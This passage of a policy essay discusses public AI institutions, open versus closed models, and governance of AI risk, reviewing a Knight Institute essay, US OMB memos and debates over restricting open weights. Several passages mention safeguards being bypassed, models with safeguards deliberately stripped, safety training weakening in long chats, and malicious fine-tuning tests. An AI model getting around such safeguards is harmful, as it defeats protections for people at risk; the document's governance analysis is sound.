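Comparable totals for 2026 are hard to find, but later announcements have been similarly lopsided. At the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, governments, companies and foundations launched Current AI, a public-interest partnership that started with $400 million, according to Mozilla's *Paris AI Action Summit*. France announced €109 billion of mostly private AI investment at the same summit, more than 270 times as much even at one dollar per euro.

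Supporters reply that a public alternative can be useful without being the best. Mozilla conceded in its launch post that private companies often push the frontier, and saw the public role as making their advances more widely available. When a reporter asked whether $3.2 million could make much difference, Current AI's representative answered, "Scale is not always the measure", according to The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*.

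The reply has become stronger as open models have improved. In its 2026 strategy, Mozilla writes that the capability gap between open and closed systems is "closing fast". Mozilla has an interest in saying so and does not measure the gap, but Bertelsmann Stiftung provides some independent support. It reports that DeepSeek's researchers matched the best existing models and then transferred the abilities of their large R1 model to much smaller ones.

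Even a six-month delay would be a minor nuisance for the health service, because a model that could understand callers in June can still understand them in December. A delay matters more in cybersecurity, where a defender may face attackers with newer models. It would also matter to a public lab that wanted to influence how companies build their most advanced systems.

But this evidence is about open models, not public ones. DeepSeek is a private company, as are Meta and Google, which have also released open weights and whose power Mozilla wants to offset. Their models are good evidence that people can do a lot without closed ones, but weak evidence that a public institution could build one as good. They may even be a reason not to try. Public money might achieve more by paying for data in neglected languages, computers to run the models, and applications like the phone line, although this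 relies on companies continuing to give away capable models, and they could stop.

Bertelsmann Stiftung sees a similar choice. A government that wants a state-of-the-art model must build enormous computing power, which takes years, or rely partly on commercial suppliers. It can instead support smaller models and research into cheaper methods. That seems much more realistic for most countries, and most of Marda's examples don't need the most advanced model.

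### What governments and nonprofits have built

The main American programme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation launched as a pilot in January 2024. It gives researchers access to computing power, data and models. Marda, Sun and Surman used it as an example of public AI, and the CREATE AI Act that Marda supported would make it permanent. Mozilla backed it again when the Trump administration asked for ideas on AI policy. But Microsoft and Nvidia supply some of the pilot's resources, so researchers who use it may still be using those companies' technology.

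California has planned something similar. A 2025 state law, SB 53, set up a consortium to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster, with a report due by 1 January 2027. The law left funding to a later budget, so CalCompute is still a long way from offering an alternative.

Ai2, which makes the OLMo models and publishes their training data, has produced more. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia announced $152 million for Ai2 to build open models for science, with slightly more than half coming from Nvidia. The sum was large compared with the $850 million that Mozilla had counted for all public labs over five years, but it made one of the best public projects partly dependent on the dominant chip company.

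Other governments have started with computing power too. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists the European Union's AI Factories, Canada's Sovereign AI Compute Strategy and India's Open Cloud Compute. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Public AI Policy Brief* criticises Europe's programmes as fragmented and designed largely to help private companies enter the market. Cheap computing for start-ups may increase competition, but it doesn't ensure that anyone builds the mine detector. The foundation instead wants the EU to support a family of open source models under democratic control.

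Current AI has tried to connect the pieces through Alpha Chat, an open source chatbot. Ten organisations, including Mozilla, Hugging Face and the MIT Media Lab, built it in seven weeks, each contributing a part such as the model or the safety tools. The Next Web doubts whether a nonprofit can out-build companies that give models away to win customers. Still, seven weeks is quick, and the project is close to what Marda and his co-authors had in mind, with many groups sharing components and no single owner.

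Since Marda left, Mozilla has argued in more commercial and international terms. Surman wants Canada, the EU and other "middle powers" to form an open source coalition, and says that a US decision to suspend access to Mythos, an Anthropic model, alarmed governments and companies abroad. In its 2026 strategy, Mozilla admits that closed systems are winning because they are easier to use, and predicts that open ones will win only when they become the better deal. Mozilla also calls computing power "the choke point", but none of its own plans for the year would add much of it. The plans are for developer tools, a data marketplace, work with governments and businesses, investments and community events.

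## Where should governments act to prevent harm from AI?

Open models and public institutions could change who controls AI, but people would still misuse it and make mistakes with it. Mulligan, Marda and Wang address these risks in *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published on 16 March 2026. They think governments pay too much attention to AI models and too little to the people, organisations and rules around them.

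The usual approach, which they call model-centric governance, is to reduce risk by testing models, putting safeguards on their inputs and outputs, and limiting access to their weights. The EU AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risks", and presumes that a model poses such risks if training it took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Supporters hope that fixing a model once will make all its later uses safer.

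### Four criticisms of current rules

Mulligan, Marda and Wang first object that current frameworks treat each component separately. Each company makes its own part less dangerous, but nobody checks whether fewer people get hurt. In their terms, this reduces hazards (possible sources of future damage) but not necessarily harms (damage that has happened).

Their main example is Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people in 2005. The levees around New Orleans broke, and the government later built a $14.5 billion flood control system. But depleted public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also made the flood deadlier, and better levees don't fix those problems. The example is less one-sided than they make it sound, because much of the city would have stayed dry if the levees had held. The levees may well have been the best thing to fix, but nobody could know that without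 looking at the rest of the system.

Something similar can happen with AI. Suppose 1,000 people a month use one app to make fake nude pictures of women they know, and the developer adds safeguards that stop 900 of them. If 800 of those 900 switch to another app, misuse of the first app falls by 90%, but the number of people making the pictures falls by only 10%.

Companies also judge most of these risks themselves. Under the EU AI Act, a firm that sells hiring software can assess its own compliance without involving an outside body. The essay draws on the regulation scholars Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who argue that companies lack independence and represent few people beyond those with an economic stake. Other scholars see self-assessment as the only realistic option, because companies have far more expertise and money than governments. Mulligan, Marda and Wang agree that regulators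 need the companies' knowledge, but don't think that knowledge is enough.

Their third complaint is that official frameworks mention public consultation, staff training and human backups, but the government institutes that study AI safety in Britain and the United States mostly run technical tests on models. When the two institutes examined OpenAI's o1 before its release, they relied mainly on standard industry benchmarks. Such tests can miss problems that develop in use. For instance, a chatbot's safety training can become less effective during a long conversation, and some users have reported harm to their mental health. Carmakers have to plan for "ordinary abuse" of their vehicles, even when a contract forbids it, and the essay suggests AI companies should do the same.

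Finally, the frameworks focus on models even where intervening elsewhere would work better. A malicious user can often get around a model's safeguards or choose a model that has none. This seems a fair complaint about policy as a whole, but less fair to the two institutes, since somebody has to test models, and other agencies are better placed to deal with schools, hospitals and the police.

### Starting from the harm

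The alternative is a sociotechnical approach, which assesses risk across the people, organisations, rules and technology involved in a use of AI. Policymakers would choose a harm to prevent, map the system that produces it, and only then decide where to act. The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) similarly argues that policies work better when they precisely identify the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it.

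To choose that actor, Mulligan, Marda and Wang borrow four criteria from Abbott and Snidal:

- Independence: does it have a stake in the result?
- Representativeness: does it speak for the people affected?
- Expertise: does it understand the harm and the technology?
- Operational capacity: does it have the staff, tools and access to do the job?

Few organisations do well on all four, so several usually have to share the work. The essay's worked example is image-based sexual abuse, which covers both real intimate images that people share without consent and AI-generated fakes of real people. It separates three harms:

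| Harm | Where to act | Who should act |
|---|---|---|
| Training data contain real images of abuse | The dataset, before training | Dataset developers, using databases from groups that work with victims |
| A model reproduces a real image or makes a fake one | The model's outputs | Model developers, with victims' groups helping to define abuse and outside auditors checking the results |
| People spread the images | Websites, apps and platforms | Victims, who report images, and platforms, which remove them |

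Dataset developers are a good choice for the first harm because they control what goes into a dataset, and cleaning one dataset helps every model that uses it. But they may not know which images are abusive. Services such as StopNCII and Take It Down work directly with victims and keep databases that developers can check their images against. A similar arrangement already exists for child sexual abuse material. Experts at the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children identify each illegal image once and share its digital fingerprint, which many platforms use to find and remove copies automatically.

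For the third harm, Congress has already passed two laws. A 2022 law lets victims sue people who disclose intimate images of them. The Take It Down Act of 2025 targets people who knowingly publish such images, including fakes, and requires platforms to set up a removal process. The Biden White House also obtained voluntary promises from companies further along the chain, including payment firms that agreed to help restrict their services for businesses that produce or publish this material.

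The example illustrates the method well, but Mulligan, Marda and Wang give no figures on whether any of these measures reduced abuse. It is also a relatively easy case. People were sharing intimate images without consent long before generative AI, so victims' groups, reporting systems and some laws already existed.

The essay does not discuss how open-weight models make the second harm harder to prevent. A company with a closed image generator can filter every picture on its own servers, but somebody who runs an open-weight model at home can turn the filter off. For these models, prevention would depend more on cleaning the training data and removing images from platforms.

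### Rules for uses instead of models

The essay makes four recommendations:

1. Policymakers should begin by mapping the technical and organisational parts of the system behind a particular harm.
2. Deployers should assess and reduce the risks of their own uses of AI, not every risk that AI might pose.
3. Regulators should require or encourage developers and deployers to bring in outside experts, both to choose safety measures and, where relevant, to carry them out.
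4. Governments and companies should pay for research and facilities to test AI in realistic conditions, including the people who use it.

US rules on federal agencies' own use of AI already follow part of this advice. Under Biden, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) set minimum safeguards for uses that affected people's rights or safety. These rules suit the government because its uses vary widely. Agencies reported more than 2,000 uses in 2024, and *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) mentions software that finds invasive bullfrogs and a tool that assesses veterans' risk of suicide. A rule about uses can exempt the bullfrog software, much as Marda wanted for his turtle example.

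Mulligan, Marda and Wang write that the Trump administration left these requirements "intact". Legally, it did not. In April 2025 OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) rescinded and replaced the earlier memo. The structure did mostly survive, but Friedler and Selbst found several important changes. (Friedler contributed to the Biden memo, so she may have a stake in the comparison.)

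| | Biden memo, 2024 | Trump memo, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses that need safeguards | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" | One "high-impact" category, covering much the same uses |
| Testing, impact assessment and monitoring | Required | Required |
| AI that fails the requirements | Agencies must stop using it | Agencies must stop using it |
| Telling people whom an AI-assisted decision harms | Required | Removed |
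| Letting people opt out | Required | Removed, though pilots should offer it when possible |
| Discrimination | Covers unlawful discrimination and other harmful bias | Covers only unlawful discrimination; "equity" and "bias" no longer appear |
| Elections and education | On the list of uses presumed to need safeguards | Not on the list |

Some of these changes matter more than they might seem to. An agency can still decide that software for spotting cheating students is high-impact, since the definition includes access to education. But an official has to explain in writing why a listed use should not count as high-impact, whereas somebody has to notice the risk of an unlisted use before it can be considered.

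The new memo keeps a right to human review and appeal, "when appropriate". But without notice, a person who loses a benefit may not know that AI played a part in the decision, and so may not think to challenge it. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, also found that as of January 2026 OMB's guidance did not fully address eight of ten privacy challenges that experts had identified.

The essay is right that both administrations regulated uses of AI, and this continuity is good evidence that the approach can survive a change of party. But "intact" is too strong, because people affected by federal AI lost some protection.

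### Can governments rely on deployers?

Mulligan, Marda and Wang want deployers to manage the risks of their own uses, but they warn that companies and agencies can't be trusted to do this alone. They therefore recommend that outsiders help deployers and check their work. A deployer knows how its staff use a system and can switch it off, so it has operational capacity and some of the expertise, but it lacks independence.

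Federal agencies are a test case for rules on deployers, because they deploy AI and had to meet OMB's requirements by 3 April 2026. Each agency classifies its own uses of AI. Its chief AI officer can waive requirements or exempt small pilots, and the reviewer of an impact assessment, though described as independent, works for the same agency. OMB can ask to see the decisions, and agencies have to publish summaries of them.

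The results were mixed. According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the Department of Veterans Affairs reported on the safeguards for its 90 active high-impact uses and withdrew four others from active use. NASA said its only high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that nobody had finished the independent review. The departments of Justice and Homeland Security had not published updated inventories. Homeland Security's uses include Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents identify people by photographing them and matching their faces against a database.

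The Department of Energy took two Microsoft Copilot tools off its high-impact list, which exempted them from the requirements. This may have been reasonable, since an office assistant is rarely used to decide anyone's rights. But a department that wanted to avoid the rules could do the same thing, and outsiders would find it hard to tell the difference. Having an independent body check these classifications would be fairly cheap and would fit the essay's third recommendation better than either memo does.

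Private deployers may find it harder to check the models they use. A clinic that uses a language model to turn recorded consultations into notes probably has nobody who can test it, and if the model is closed, the clinic can't inspect its internals. The essay suggests shared infrastructure for small businesses and other deployers with limited resources. It also says that outside experts need lasting funding, but does not settle who should pay. The source of funding matters because an auditor who depends on fees from a clinic or software company is less independent than one with public money.

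### Should governments restrict weights?

Rules for deployers work only if deployers are willing to follow them. Someone who downloads an open-weight model to plan a cyberattack is also a deployer, and will ignore requirements such as impact assessments. The case for restricting weights is strongest when deployers intend harm like this.

Mulligan, Marda and Wang neither support nor oppose such restrictions. They class limits on access to weights as model-centric governance, and they find many criticisms of that approach "compelling". Critics say that it does little to prevent harm and holds back research, competition and useful applications. But the three write that their essay's goal "isn't to settle this debate but to structure it", and they call model evaluations and safeguards necessary, though insufficient.

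In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) make the opposing case. They note that nobody can recall released weights or protect their safeguards, and that licences forbidding misuse are hard to enforce. Even careful users can weaken a model's safeguards by accident, as the clinic could when training a model on its own notes, and standard tests may not detect the change.

They propose tiered release, in which developers would have to show that a model is safe enough to publish, with stricter conditions for more capable models. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, a later article by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, suggests that in high-stakes fields developers might give some weights only to verified users for approved purposes. It also reports that Hugging Face hosts thousands of models from which people have deliberately removed the safeguards.

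At present, developers mostly decide for themselves whether a model is safe to release. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, it trained a copy to carry out malicious tasks and concluded that the model was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing ones. The comparison is sensible, because withholding a model achieves little if people can download an equally dangerous one. But Özcan and colleagues point out that the baseline changes as new models are released. If each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, the total risk can grow a great deal without anyone having decided to accept it.

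*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, an August 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that governments should allow open release by default. They should restrict it only when evidence makes them confident that it poses an unacceptable risk they can't reduce in a way that has fewer drawbacks. Other organizations can often prevent the harm. Banks can block payments, security companies can fix vulnerabilities, and suppliers can control the ingredients of dangerous weapons. This is close to the Knight Institute essay's approach. However, the commentary also relied on the claim that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. Models have become much more capable since it was published, so that claim needs newer evidence.

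Restrictions also face a practical objection. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, argue that limiting the spread of advanced AI becomes harder as more developers learn to build it, and that limits block good uses along with bad ones. They recommend preparing society for the AI that does spread, in addition to limits at the source.

The disagreement depends largely on how well people can stop a particular harm after a model is released. A platform that removes an intimate image within an hour may prevent much of the damage, but a single failure to stop somebody using a model to help make a contagious virus could be enough for a disaster. The map for that harm would include the model, the companies that make DNA to order, laboratories and public health agencies. Releasing the model would be safer if every DNA company screened its orders reliably,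 but if some did not, the developer might be the last actor able to stop the attack. The essay's method could therefore support restricting the weights of a few models, despite its general scepticism of model-centric governance.

Filtering training data could make the choice less stark. The essay cites a 2025 paper, *Deep Ignorance*, in which Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats before training their models. Up to 10,000 steps of further training largely failed to teach the models the missing material. They could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it in a prompt or through a search tool, so filtering is a partial defence. It also suits a narrow area of virology better than cybersecurity, because a model that knows nothing about software vulnerabilities would be much less useful to the people who fix them.

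The two sides are closer on testing. The AI Frontiers commentary would accept, if necessary, a rule requiring developers of the most advanced models to get outside evaluations before release, share the findings with government institutes and document their reasons for publishing. Özcan and colleagues would go further and make permission to release the weights depend on the results. Either rule would involve independent experts before release, after which the weights can't be recalled. The voluntary review that the White House showed companies in August 2026 left out American open-weight models.
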